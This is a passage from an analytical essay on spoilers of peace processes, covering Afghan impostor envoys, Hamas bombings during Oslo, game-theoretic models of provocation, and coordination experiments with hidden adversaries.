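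A disrupter who cannot read the traffic has to block all of it or guess, as the Japanese telegraph censors did when they delayed nearly every foreign telegram. A disrupter who can read it knows which message or person the two sides depend on. For this reason, some computer protocols that rely on random choices have to keep those choices secret. Codes give only partial protection, because they don't hide a person's location. According to the August account, Baradar's location exposed him.

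Reading messages also helps a disrupter decide when to act. Stedman noted that spoilers like to strike when talks are making progress, and they can usually judge this only from public events. Someone who reads the messages can see progress that neither side has announced. Eide said the arrests came just as his contacts were intensifying. A well-informed disrupter would have acted then, but the timing does not prove that one did.

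Acting on an intercepted message may reveal the interception. Hall needed a bribed telegraph clerk to explain how Britain knew. An arrest needs less explanation because police routinely arrest wanted men, and the Taliban's second-in-command was one. Karzai's government could suspect that Pakistan had meant to disrupt the talks, but a lucky raid would have looked much the same from Kabul.

### The impostor and the assassin

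Later in 2010, an impostor met Afghan and NATO officials while posing as Mullah Akhtar Muhammad Mansour, a former civil aviation minister and senior member of the Quetta Shura. He came to three meetings, reportedly for pay, before they found out, according to MPR News' *Taliban representative involved in Afghan talks said to be impostor* (2010). Britain had flown him to Kabul on a military aircraft. He reportedly also met Karzai, though Karzai denied it, according to WBUR's *Afghan President Denies He Met Taliban Impostor* (2010).

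There had been warning signs. In press reports reposted in Hot Air's *Karzai aide* (2010), American officials said afterwards that the visitor was a few inches shorter than Mansour and had not brought the companions he promised. The CIA's station chief in Kabul was sceptical, but British intelligence thought the contact was real. At the third meeting, a man who had known Mansour years earlier said the visitor was not him. Afghanistan's parliament and its new High Peace Council both included former members of the Taliban, so officials could have asked one of them to identify the visitor at the start, though this would have let more people into the secret.

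Nobody established who the impostor was. Officials quoted by the New Statesman (2010) thought he might have been after money or working for Pakistani intelligence, while others suspected the Taliban. Even if he only wanted money, he would have harmed the talks about as much as a saboteur. The Taliban's public statements could not help identify him. According to the Long War Journal (2010), Mullah Omar dismissed all reports of negotiations as "baseless propaganda", and he would probably have said so whether the envoy was real or false.

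In September 2011, a man posing as a Taliban envoy killed Burhanuddin Rabbani, a former president who led the High Peace Council and Karzai's effort to reach a settlement. The man arrived in Kabul that month with a compact disc of what seemed to be a recorded peace offer from the Taliban. Karzai listened to it before leaving for New York, according to VOA's *Karzai* (2011). The man waited four days in a guest house to see Rabbani, and on 20 September, at Rabbani's home, he set off a bomb hidden in his turban. The blast also wounded Masoom Stanekzai, the adviser who had given Karzai the disc. Afghan intelligence blamed the Quetta Shura, but the Taliban did not claim the attack.

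Karzai said, "Their messengers are coming and killing," in a speech quoted in Arab News' *Afghan president says talks with Taleban useless*. He said he could not find Mullah Omar or the Taliban's council, so the other side in any negotiation was Pakistan. His government suspended all talks with the Taliban. *Is the Afghan Peace Process Really in Shambles?*, an article in the journal *Nação e Defesa*, stresses that the suspension was temporary and that Karzai had said on the day of the killing that it would not deter him.

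Here is a made-up example of how false envoys can do this. Suppose officials gain 10 from receiving a genuine envoy and lose 30 from receiving a false one. As in the stand-down game, they should then agree to a meeting only if they are at least 0.75 confident that the envoy is genuine. At first they believe that one envoy in ten is false. Their checks pass every genuine envoy and catch half of the false ones, so an envoy who passes is genuine with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.95, and they meet him. After they discover an impostor, they decide that half of all envoys may be false. The next envoy to pass the same checks is genuine with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67, so they turn him away, even if he does speak for the Taliban.

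An assassin also increases the potential loss from accepting a false envoy. If that loss rises from 30 to 90, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.9. Even if officials come to believe that only two envoys in ten are false, one who passes the checks is genuine with probability 0.89, which is still below the threshold. A genuine envoy cannot improve these odds by being more sincere, and neither could an honest AI agent once another program had sent messages in its name.

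The way the Afghan government conducted its contacts with the Taliban made it difficult to check envoys more carefully. According to the Afghanistan Analysts Network, Francesc Vendrell, a former UN and EU envoy, said the morning after Rabbani's death that Karzai had "established no proper channel" to the Taliban and that there were many improvised ones. He added that envoys on both sides were taking enormous risks. Having several channels makes it harder for a disrupter to cut off all contact, but it also gives an impostor more channels to try. Karzai had a recording, but he could not tell from it who had sent the man who carried it. Officials could have asked each new envoy for something only the real leadership could deliver, such as a halt to attacks in one district on an agreed day.

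## Bombings during the Oslo peace process

A halt to attacks on an agreed day can show that an envoy speaks for the fighters, while an attack can undermine leaders who have signed a peace agreement even if all their messages arrive intact. During the 1990s the Palestinian Islamist movement Hamas repeatedly bombed Israelis while Israel and the PLO were negotiating and carrying out the Oslo accords, a series of agreements on Palestinian self-rule in the West Bank and Gaza. Most of these bombing campaigns failed to stop the process. The bombings of early 1996 did far more damage, although the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, had just become stronger.

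The political scientists Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter think the damage was greater because Arafat had become stronger. In *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), they argue that extremists are most likely to derail a peace process when the side they attack believes the other side's moderates are strong enough to stop attacks.

### Why an attack reflects on the moderates

A simplified version of Kydd and Walter's model has three players: a government, moderate leaders on the other side who have reached an agreement with it, and extremists from the moderates' community who want the agreement to fail. In the Oslo case, these are Israel, the PLO and Hamas.

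The moderates know whether they mean to keep the agreement, but the government does not. It also has trouble seeing how hard they are working to restrain the extremists, so it has to judge mainly by whether attacks happen. Events then run in this order:

1. The government and the moderates sign an agreement that leaves each of them exposed if the other breaks it.
2. The moderates decide how hard to police the extremists. Leaders who want the peace to last will try to prevent attacks, while leaders who plan to go back to war have less reason to bother.
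3. The extremists try to carry out an attack. Their chance of success depends on how hard the moderates are trying to stop them and on how capable the moderates are.
4. The government sees whether an attack happens and revises its opinion of the moderates. It then either carries out its side of the agreement or backs out.

The government can reasonably react to an attack even though it knows the extremists want it to back out. It already assumed the extremists were hostile, but the attack is evidence about the moderates, because attacks succeed more often when the moderates aren't trying to stop them, whatever the attackers' motives.

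How much the government learns from an attack depends on how much the moderates could have done to prevent it. If they control the police, the prisons and the territory, a sincere effort would stop most attacks, so a successful one suggests that they did not sincerely try. If they control very little, attacks will succeed whatever the moderates intend. Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), write that Israelis often asked whether Arafat was unable to stop attacks or unwilling to.

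### How far trust falls

In the stand-down game, the government should carry out the agreement only if it is at least 0.75 confident that the other side will do the same. Suppose it starts out believing that the moderates are trustworthy with probability 0.8. An attack occurs with probability 0.1 if the moderates are strong and trustworthy, and with probability 0.6 if they are strong and untrustworthy. After an attack, the probability that the moderates are trustworthy is (0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), which is 0.08/0.2, or 0.4. This is below 0.75, so the government backs out.

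Suppose the moderates are weak, so that even trustworthy ones suffer an attack with probability 0.5. The probability stays at 0.6 for untrustworthy moderates, because strength matters little when leaders don't use it. Trust after an attack is then 0.4/0.52, or about 0.77, and the agreement survives.

| | Strong moderates | Weak moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack if they are trustworthy | 0.1 | 0.5 |
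| Chance of an attack if they are untrustworthy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Trust after an attack | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| Government's expected payoff from standing down after an attack | -14 | 0.8 |
| Trust if no attack happens | 0.9 | 0.83 |

The bottom row shows that strength also helps the moderates. A month without violence is better evidence of their good faith when they were able to prevent attacks than when they were merely lucky.

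The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Trust of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the moderates are trustworthy, and the government needs at least 3 to 1. An attack divides the odds by 6 if the moderates are strong (0.6/0.1) and by 1.2 if they are weak (0.6/0.5). To remain confident after an attack that strong moderates failed to stop, the government would need starting odds of 18 to 1, or trust of about 0.95, which few governments have in a recent enemy.

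Extremists therefore face a trade-off. In this example, about one in five attacks gets through against strong moderates, but one is enough. About half get through against weak moderates, but the extremists need two, because it takes a second attack to lower trust to about 0.74. This assumes the government treats the second attack as new evidence. If it has already decided that the moderates can't control anything, later attacks may hardly matter.

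A government may also be unsure how strong the moderates are. If it thinks they are strong with probability s, whether or not they are trustworthy, then trustworthy moderates suffer an attack with probability 0.5 - 0.4s. With trust starting at 0.8, the agreement survives an attack only if that probability is at least 0.45. An attack therefore ends the agreement if the government sees more than a one-in-eight chance that the moderates were strong enough to stop it.

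### The attacks from 1993 to 2001

Hamas concentrated its violence around six political events between 1993 and 2001.

| Attacks | Nearby event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 1993: four bombs, 3 killed | Signing of the first Oslo accord in September | Both sides began to carry it out |
| April 1994 | Cairo agreement on Gaza and Jericho | The two sides signed it in May |
| October 1994 | Peace treaty between Israel and Jordan | The two countries signed it that month |
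| February–March 1996: four bombings in eight days, 57 killed | Palestinian election in January, Israeli election in May | The governing Labor party lost to the hardline Likud |
| July–October 1998: ten attacks | Wye agreement on further Israeli withdrawals | The two sides signed it on 23 October |
| December 2000–February 2001 | Israeli election in February | Labor lost again |

The first three campaigns fit the model well. Just before the first accord, a poll found that three-quarters of Israelis expected it to increase violence, though most supported it. By 1994 only 35 percent thought the PLO could control terrorism even after taking over Gaza and Jericho. Arafat did not yet govern most of the places where Hamas operated, and his police were few and badly trained. Shimon Peres, a senior minister in Yitzhak Rabin's government, used to say that Israel didn't expect complete success from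 the PLO but would like to see "100 percent effort".

On 20 January 1996 Arafat won 88 percent of the vote in the first Palestinian election, with the heaviest turnout in Gaza, Hamas's home ground. Israelis could now reasonably expect him to act against Hamas without losing his legitimacy. Four bombings followed, beginning on 25 February. Hamas carried out three, and a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, carried out the fourth. The bombings killed 57 people and, according to Pearlman, injured 216. Israeli public support for the peace process fell sharply between February and May, and Likud's leader, Benjamin Netanyahu, became prime minister. Three more suicide bombings over the next two years gave him reasons to delay doing what Israel had already agreed to do.

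Netanyahu nevertheless signed the Wye agreement in 1998, after ten attacks in four months. Israeli support for the Oslo process had recovered from 43.9 percent in August 1997 to 57.3 percent in October 1998, and Netanyahu, with his narrow majority, could not easily ignore it. The agreement also made each Israeli withdrawal depend on Palestinian security measures, such as arresting suspects and collecting weapons, and assigned the CIA to check that these measures were carried out.

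Kydd and Walter recommend this kind of outside monitoring, and the example shows why it should work. The government's trust in the strong moderates has fallen to 0.4 after an attack. Suppose trustworthy moderates always try to stop attacks, untrustworthy ones never do, and a monitor reports correctly nine times in ten whether they tried. A favourable report raises trust to 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86, and the agreement survives. The government no longer has to infer effort from the number of bombs. But the monitor is another channel that a disrupter can try to cut or discredit.

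The explanation is less convincing for the period between the Wye agreement and December 2000, when there was little terrorism. Kydd and Walter think Hamas kept quiet before the 1999 Israeli election because Netanyahu was in office and violence would have turned voters against him, helping his more dovish challenger, Ehud Barak. That may be right, but it is a different mechanism. Bombings that make Israelis distrust the Palestinians should help hardliners whoever is in office. But if voters simply punish a government that fails to protect them, bombings would have hurt Labor in 1996 without changing anyone's opinion of Arafat.

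Kydd and Walter explain the quiet during the Camp David negotiations of July 2000 by saying that Barak was too committed to peace for violence to deter him. But Rabin was also committed, and Hamas bombed anyway. They answer that by 2000 Hamas had learned from its failures in 1993 and 1994. With enough such adjustments, their account can fit almost any pattern of attacks, so the timing of the attacks supports it less strongly than the table might suggest.

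The campaign before the 2001 election is also a weak test, because Barak would probably have been in serious trouble even without Hamas's attacks. Israelis did think Arafat was strong, and his release of jailed Hamas members suggested that he was not interested in stopping attacks. But the Camp David talks had already failed, many Israelis blamed Arafat for rejecting Barak's terms, and a Palestinian uprising had been under way since the autumn.

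### Other explanations for 1996

The main evidence for the model is that attacks failed when Arafat looked weak and worked when he looked strong. But much else had changed between 1994 and 1996. The later bombings killed far more people. Hamas had aimed some of its 1994 attacks at settlers in the occupied territories, but in 1996 it bombed Israeli cities, where most of the government's supporters lived. An Israeli opposed to the accords had murdered Rabin in November 1995, and Peres faced an election within months. Any of these changes could have made the bombings more damaging, even if opinions of Arafat had stayed the same.

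Hamas may also have had a simpler motive, revenge. In January 1996 Israel killed Yahiya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb maker, and hundreds of thousands of Palestinians demonstrated to mourn him. Pearlman describes the three Hamas bombings that followed as revenge. Kydd and Walter doubt that revenge explains the general pattern, because a study of events from 1991 to 1995 found that Israel tended to reciprocate Palestinian cooperation and hostility, while the Palestinians did not reciprocate Israel's. That study ends just before Ayyash's death. It also treats the PLO and Hamas as one actor, so it can hardly establish what motivated Hamas in particular. Even if the motive was revenge, the model could still hold, because it concerns what Israelis infer from an attack, and they may draw the same conclusion whatever the bombers wanted.

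Pearlman's explanation emphasises the struggle over who leads the Palestinians. Opposition to Oslo was not enough to cause attacks, since the left-wing factions inside the PLO also opposed it but did not attack. They apparently held back because they depended on the PLO's money and had little popular support to gain. Hamas had its own funds and a large following. It had also tried other ways to secure a place in Palestinian politics. Arafat invited it to join the PLO, but dropped the idea when it demanded 40 percent of the seats.

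Hamas itself may not have acted as a single group. In late summer 1995 its leaders in Gaza unofficially halted the bombings, and several were willing to support a lasting ceasefire if Arafat stopped arresting their members, but the movement's political bureau in Amman effectively vetoed the ceasefire. After Ayyash's death, a group believed to be a splinter from Hamas claimed two of the bombings, while leaders in Gaza denied any involvement. Israelis were trying to work out from these attacks whether Arafat controlled Hamas, although it was unclear whether anyone controlled it.

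The model also assumes that leaders who hold back from fighting extremists are probably planning to break the agreement. Arafat had another reason to hold back. In 1994 an official of the Palestinian Authority, the self-governing body that Arafat headed, said that even rounding up suspects would make it lose legitimacy among its own people. A leader who sincerely wants peace may still tolerate some attacks to remain in power. After the 1996 bombings the Authority arrested about 1,200 people and raided institutions that Hamas dominated. By then 59 percent of Palestinians approved of its measures and about 70 percent said they did not support the attacks. The crackdown could raise or lower Israelis' trust in Arafat, because it showed that he was now willing to act but also that he might have been able to act earlier.

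Bueno de Mesquita (2005), in *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, identifies another reason moderates might ration their help. In his model, former militants who accept a government's offer can help it find those still fighting. The government will no longer need this help once it has defeated the extremists, so the former militants provide it only while the government keeps its promises. A lapse in policing could therefore be a way to press a government that is falling behind on its commitments. Arafat may have had some cause to do this, since Israel doubled its settler population in the seven years after the first accord, according to Pearlman. Israelis who saw only the bombs could not easily tell such pressure from bad faith.

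In the same model, violence might also increase after concessions because the moderates leave the movement. While the movement is united, the amount of violence is a compromise between its moderates and its extremists. If the extremists want ten attacks a month, the moderates want two, and the two factions have equal influence, there will be six. When the moderates accept the government's offer and leave, the extremists decide alone. They may have lost money and recruits, but if they can still carry out ten attacks a month, violence rises even though nobody is timing attacks to wreck the deal.

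How long the violence lasts helps distinguish the explanations. Attacks should cluster around negotiations and then subside if extremists are trying to stop an agreement, but stay frequent for longer if the moderates have simply left. Bueno de Mesquita cites the Basque separatist group ETA, which killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977 and 235 in the three years from 1978, the year Spain granted the Basque Country partial autonomy. The number of killings remained high throughout the 1980s. The Israeli–Palestinian record looks more mixed. Palestinian attacks killed 258 Israelis in the six years after the first accord, compared with 160 in the six years before, but Hamas also stopped for long periods, most notably during the Camp David talks. The pauses are also disputed. Kydd and Walter count only two Hamas bombs between October 1994 and February 1996, while Pearlman counts five suicide bombings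 by August 1995.

### What comparisons of many agreements can show

One conflict isn't enough to show how dangerous these attacks are in general. One approach is to compare agreements that extremists attacked with agreements they left alone. The comparison matters because peace agreements often fail anyway. According to figures Pearlman cites, 31 of 38 accords signed between 1988 and 1998 lasted no more than three years. Someone who looked only at accords that extremists had attacked would therefore find many failures even if the attacks had no effect.

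Extremists also choose which agreements to attack. They may go after the most promising ones, since they have no need to attack a deal that is collapsing. Kydd and Walter cite the seizure of 52 American hostages in Tehran in 1979 as an example. Three days earlier, Iran's relatively moderate prime minister had met the US national security adviser and been photographed shaking his hand. But extremists may also pick agreements already in trouble, where one more attack might be enough to end them.

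A made-up example shows how much this choice can distort the results. Suppose half of all agreements are sturdy and have an 80 percent chance of surviving without an attack, while the other half are fragile and have a 20 percent chance. An attack lowers either chance by 20 percentage points.

| Which agreements extremists attack | Survival after attacks | Survival without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All the sturdy ones | 60% | 20% |
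| All the fragile ones | 0% | 80% |
| Half of each | 30% | 50% |

Comparing the two columns gives the true effect of violence only in the bottom row. If extremists attack the sturdy agreements, violence seems to triple the chance of peace, and if they attack the fragile ones, it seems four times as harmful as it is.

Both kinds of selection may have occurred during the Oslo process. The 1996 bombings came when Palestinian approval of the process was at its peak of 80 percent and Palestinian support for violence against Israelis had fallen to 20 percent. The attacks before the 2001 election came after the main negotiations had failed. Averaging the effects of these two sets of attacks would not give a very useful estimate of how a bombing affects an agreement.

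Reiter's study of 300 civil war agreements from 1990 to 2011 found that spoiling is predictable and dangerous only in particular circumstances. Reiter separates attempts to end an agreement from attempts to change or enforce its terms. An armed group that wants a seat in parliament may plant the same bomb as one that wants the war to resume, but negotiators could satisfy only the first group with concessions. If a dataset counts both as spoilers, the average effect of spoiling will look smaller than the effect of a determined attempt to wreck a deal.

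Mediators can prepare for spoiling because it is predictable, but that predictability also makes its effects harder to measure. If spoiling is more common in certain kinds of agreement, those agreements may also be more or less likely to survive for other reasons. This selection effect might even explain some of the cases in which spoiling seems to strengthen peace.

A government's choice of negotiating partners creates a similar problem before any bombing takes place. Olson Lounsbery (2023) notes that a government facing several rebel groups may make peace with one of them, hoping to negotiate with the others later or to concentrate its forces against them. Her study suggests that the groups a government will leave out can be predicted. A government might exclude the smallest group because it seems harmless, or the most extreme because negotiating with it seems hopeless, and these choices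 would lead to very different amounts of violence.

American University (2016) describes Joseph Young's work with Michael Findley on terrorism by fringe groups in civil wars. Young uses Colombia as an example in *Terrorism, Spoilers, and the Barriers to Resolving Civil Wars*. The government was close to ending its war with the FARC, the country's best-known rebel army, but another leftist group, the ELN, had been fighting its own war for decades. Peace probably depended on both groups stopping. Even if the FARC kept every promise it made, Colombians would still see attacks if the ELN kept fighting.

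Stedman believes that whether spoilers succeed depends on outsiders acting as "custodians of peace". The Wye agreement, with its American monitors, is consistent with that view. But outsiders choose which agreements to guard, and they may prefer ones that already have a good chance of lasting.

Researchers could better isolate the effect of bombings by comparing bombs that exploded with bombs that failed to. Extremists chose the time and target the same way in both cases, and a faulty detonator has nothing to do with how sturdy the agreement is or how hard the moderates are trying. If agreements did much worse after explosions than after duds, the explosions would be the most likely reason. Duds are rare, though, and even a dud may frighten people who hear about it.

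## Third parties who use only words, in a model and two experiments

If a bomb that fails to explode can still frighten people, a disrupter may need only words. In September 2000 Ariel Sharon, then the leader of Israel's opposition, walked on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and the visit helped to set off a Palestinian uprising. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström show that a public statement can make a fight more likely, even when the speaker gives up nothing to make it and both sides know that the speaker wants a fight.

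### The conflict game

Two leaders, A and B, each choose a hawkish action, such as sending troops to a disputed border, or a dovish one, such as keeping them at home. Each leader receives:

| | The other is hawkish | The other is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | -c | μ - c |
| Dovish | -d | 0 |

Here c is the leader's own cost of being hawkish, which the other leader doesn't know. A leader gains μ by being hawkish against a dovish opponent and loses d by being dovish against a hawkish one. If the other leader is hawkish with probability p, being hawkish rather than dovish is worth μ - c + (d - μ)p.

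When d is larger than μ, this value rises with p, so each side's aggression makes aggression more attractive to the other. Economists call such actions strategic complements. When μ is larger than d, the actions are strategic substitutes, and each side's aggression makes the other more inclined to back down, as in the game of chicken. The stand-down game has strategic complements. Subtracting 10 from all its payoffs gives this table with c = 10, μ = 0 and d = 40, except that in the stand-down game both sides know each other's costs.

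Suppose μ is 10, d is 85, and each leader's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 95. About one leader in ten has a cost below 10 and will be hawkish whatever the other does. Another one in ten has a cost above 85 and will always be dovish. The rest want to match their opponent.

Fear then spreads upwards from the committed hawks. A leader with a cost of 15 would rather have peace, but a one-in-ten chance of facing a committed hawk is enough to make that leader hawkish too. A leader with a cost of 20 now has more opponents to fear, and the same reasoning continues at higher costs. Reassurance spreads downwards from the committed doves in the same way. The two meet at a cost of 47.5, with hawkish leaders below and dovish leaders above, so each leader is hawkish half the time and both are dovish one time in four.

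### How a hawkish extremist starts a fight

Baliga and Sjöström add a third player, an extremist from A's country who knows A's cost. A hawkish extremist wants A to be aggressive and B to be peaceful. Before the leaders choose, the extremist either makes a provocative public statement or keeps quiet.

If A is going to fight anyway, or is so peaceful that A will never fight, a provocation would only put B on guard. The extremist therefore speaks up only when A is wavering and will fight if B seems likely to. B knows this and takes the provocation as a sign that A is about to turn hawkish, so B turns hawkish too unless B is a committed dove. A expects that response and fights.

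Solving the model with the numbers above gives these results:

| | No extremist | Extremist keeps quiet | Extremist provokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is hawkish if A's cost is below | 47.5 | 64.2 | 77.1 |
| B is hawkish if B's cost is below | 47.5 | 68.7 | 85 |
| Chance that A is hawkish | 50% | 78% | 100% |
| Chance that B is hawkish | 50% | 72% | 89% |

Surprisingly, an extremist who keeps quiet (the middle column) still does harm. B can infer from the silence that A isn't one of the waverers, the leaders with costs between 64.2 and 77.1 who would have stayed peaceful if nobody had provoked B. With them ruled out, A is more likely to be a hawk. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's failure to bark is the clue. Overall, the extremist's presence cuts the chance that both leaders are dovish from 25 percent to about 5 percent. It makes every type of leader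 worse off, including the most hawkish, because they all want a peaceful opponent.

In the model of the Oslo bombings, an attack was evidence that the moderates might be acting in bad faith. In this model, a provocation is fairly good news about A, because there is no reason to provoke a leader who already wants war. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that Israelis could have inferred from Hamas's attacks that the Palestinian Authority's leaders were moderates. But good news about A's preferences doesn't help B if A is about to fight out of fear.

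### Why the leaders don't ignore the extremist

The extremist knows only what A already knows, so A learns nothing from the extremist's statement. But B listens because the extremist's choice to speak reveals something about A, and A listens because B does. Neither leader can gain by ignoring the statement alone, because a leader who stays dovish while the other turns hawkish loses 85. "The tricky thing is that both sides have to ignore provocation," Baliga says in Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012).

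The two leaders could try to agree to ignore the provocation, since A would rather be dovish if B were. But if B proposes this, A may suspect that B is a committed hawk setting a trap. Every leader wants the other to be peaceful, so an appeal for calm reveals little about what its sender will do. Ignoring a provocation can also make a leader look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström cite Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of his handling of the hostage crisis in Iran. They show that if looking weak harms a leader enough, there is no peaceful agreement that both leaders would keep.

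Talking can prevent a fight when there is no provocateur. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) describes a game in which fear would make every leader fight if they couldn't communicate. If committed hawks are rare enough, exchanging messages that don't themselves affect payoffs can make peace almost certain. Each leader announces "Hawk" or "Dove", and the fairly tough ones choose "Hawk" because that answer lets them find out for certain what the other will do. Once they are identified, fear can no longer spread through them to more peaceful leaders, who can then trust each other's "Dove" despite a small risk that it comes from a committed hawk. Nobody knows how far two leaders could use such messages to overcome a provocateur, and they couldn't exchange them at all if the provocateur also jammed the channel between them.

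### What a peace campaigner can do

A dovish extremist, who wants A to be peaceful above all, can't help when actions are strategic complements. The extremist would make the calming statement whatever A's cost was, so the statement carries no information and rational leaders disregard it.

With strategic substitutes, nobody heeds the hawkish extremist. Any statement that emboldened A would also make B back down. The extremist wants both, and so would make the statement every time, and A and B would learn nothing from it. A dovish extremist faces a tradeoff, because a statement that makes A back down also emboldens B. The statement is worth making only when A was about to fight and could still be deterred. Baliga and Sjöström interpret the dovish extremist's statement as a peace rally and mention Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which called for the country to disarm unilaterally.

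The results are mixed if the two numbers in the example are swapped, so that μ is 85 and d is 10. The campaigner's presence reduces the chance that A is hawkish from 50 percent to 19 percent but raises B's from 50 to 75. Both sides fight 14 percent of the time instead of 25, but both are peaceful 20 percent of the time instead of 25, and B takes advantage of A more often than before.

Which game two countries are playing therefore matters a great deal, and they may not know. In Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), actions are strategic complements when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and strategic substitutes otherwise. The two sides of one conflict may even respond to each other differently. Jaeger and Paserman, cited in the 2012 article, found that Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, while Israeli violence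 either had no effect on Palestinian violence or deterred it. A provocateur's method still works if the chance that B will back down is small, but it fails if that chance is large.

### Testing the model in Mexico City

Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, had 200 people at a university in Mexico City play this game for money, with the same numbers as in the example. They called the actions A and B so the wording wouldn't influence anyone. In the first half of each session, 101 people played without a third party, 46 with a peacemaker who earned most when both players were dovish, and 53 with a provocateur who earned most when Player 1 was hawkish and Player 2 was dovish. The third party saw Player 1's cost and publicly recommended one of the two actions. Everyone knew what the third party stood to gain. Players changed partners and roles at random over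 twelve paid rounds.

Without a third party, players chose the hawkish action 36.4 percent of the time, well below the predicted 50 percent. With a peacemaker, the rate fell to 18.5 percent, although in theory a peacemaker's words should have had no effect. With a provocateur, the rate was 33.8 percent, not significantly different from the rate without a third party. In the equilibrium described above, it should have been about 78 percent.

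One explanation Evdokimov and Garfagnini considered was the model's own, that messages matter because they reveal something about Player 1. The data rule this out. Under the model, provocateurs would send the hawkish message only when Player 1 was wavering, which Evdokimov and Garfagnini put at about 11 percent of the time (the cutoffs in the table above give nearly 14). But provocateurs sent it 49.5 percent of the time, with no clear relation to Player 1's cost.

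Players followed the messages anyway. These are the rates of hawkish choice after each message, adjusted for the players' own costs, compared with 36 percent when there was no third party:

| Message | From a peacemaker | From a provocateur |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkish | 57% | 46% |
| Dovish | 15% | 23% |

Provocateurs had little effect overall because about half their messages were dovish, which roughly offset the effect of their hawkish ones. Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that provocateurs may have wanted to look unbiased. A provocateur who sent only hawkish messages might have done more damage, or players might have stopped listening. The 57 percent figure is the least reliable in the table because only 15 of the peacemakers' 168 messages were hawkish.

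Players might also have cared about the third party's earnings. That would have made them more hawkish when a provocateur was present, which didn't happen. It would also have made them respond differently to a dovish message depending on who sent it, but the gap between 15 and 23 percent could have been due to chance.

The remaining explanation is that the messages served as focal points, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. When people want to match each other's choices and have no other way to coordinate, they may settle on whatever someone has publicly suggested, because each expects the other to notice it too. In this game, 79 percent of players had costs that made them want to match. However, this explanation was reached by ruling out others, and the effect was less robust for the peacemaker than for the provocateur. Among people who had already played the game without a third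 party, a provocateur's hawkish message still led to more hawkish choices than a dovish one (49 percent against 37), but a peacemaker's message made almost no difference (30 against 29).

Focal points give influence to anyone who can speak publicly, whatever their motive. A neutral government might therefore help two hesitating commanders by announcing "both sides will stand down at dawn", even if it knows nothing they don't. A disrupter would have reason to drown out that announcement or make a different one first.

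### Hidden adversaries on a network

In *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks*, Hajaj, Yu and colleagues (2018) studied disrupters whom nobody could identify, whereas players in Mexico City always knew whose side the third party was on. The 556 participants, recruited online, played 1,080 games. In each game, 20 players had 60 seconds to agree on red or green, while seeing only their network neighbours' choices. Each earned 15 cents for playing and another 20 cents if all 20 agreed. Some games also included two or five adversaries, each of whom earned a 40-cent bonus if the others failed to agree. These adversaries could choose colours as well as talk, so they weren't limited to words.

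The 20 players agreed in 58 percent of games without adversaries. The rate was lower with two adversaries and lower still with five. Part of the drop came from where the adversaries happened to be in the network. In 16 percent of games with two adversaries and 34 percent of those with five, some of the other players were connected to the rest only through an adversary. Players agreed in 14 to 15 percent of those games. That is close to the rate of about 17 percent expected if the network had split into two halves, each agreeing internally 58 percent of the time and matching the other's colour half the time by chance (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.5). But even direct neighbours agreed less often when adversaries were present, so the adversaries' behaviour mattered as well as their position.

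In some games, players could send text messages to all their neighbours. Messaging helped the honest players more than the adversaries. It raised the success rate by 23.5 percent when there were no adversaries, by 35.1 percent with two and by 54.5 percent with five. Publicly identifying a few players as trustworthy helped much less, and only when there were five adversaries, there were at least two trusted players, and players could send messages.

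The adversaries made little use of their chance to lie. They sent an average of 3.9 messages per game, compared with 20.6 for ordinary players. They were more likely than ordinary players to recommend the colour that most of their neighbours were not using, but not once one colour led by more than three players. When they reported how many neighbours had chosen each colour, their errors were only slightly larger than those of ordinary players.

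Hajaj and colleagues suspect that the adversaries were trying to avoid exposure, since neighbours would ignore anyone who lied blatantly. That makes sense, but the number of messages is weak evidence for it, because the trusted players had nothing to hide and sent only 5.6 per game. Some adversaries may also have been reluctant to cost 20 strangers their bonus, or may not have thought of a better plan in a minute. The adversaries lied only when the majority was small, which is better evidence of concealment and suggests that honest players would have trouble catching an adversary by checking any single message. Experiments with language models, discussed later, raise the same problem for software agents.

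### When better information doesn't bring peace

Everyone hears the extremist in Baliga and Sjöström's game, whereas Rai and Shekhar (2025), in *Cheap talk with multiple senders and receivers*, consider private messages, such as texts, between members of two ethnic groups on the verge of violence. Some people in each group will always fight, and the rest will fight if they expect violence anyway. One person in the first group knows how many people will always fight. The chance of conflict is the square of the average share of people who fight, so conflict is certain if everyone fights.

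An informed speaker who values peace above victory can't prevent the conflict. Members of her own group know that she would urge calm whatever the facts, so they learn nothing from her. The other group never believes her, because she always wants its members to stay at home. A more aggressive speaker, who would rather win a conflict than avoid one, can sometimes do better. If she values peace moderately, her advice to her own group depends on the facts, so its members can learn from it.

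Suppose committed fighters make up either 30 or 50 percent of each group. With 30 percent, the aggressive speaker tells her own group to fight, because adding everyone else to the committed fighters would greatly improve its chance of winning. If the other group sends only its committed fighters, the share fighting averages 65 percent across the two groups and the chance of conflict is about 42 percent. With 50 percent, extra fighters would improve the chance of winning less, so she tells her group to stay at home. Only the committed half of each group then fights, and the chance of conflict is 25 percent. Both figures are better than certain conflict, but conflict is less likely when there are more committed fighters. Giving the other group its own informed speaker can make conflict more likely, because in the equilibrium where both speakers are believed, one group always mobilises while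 the other holds back.

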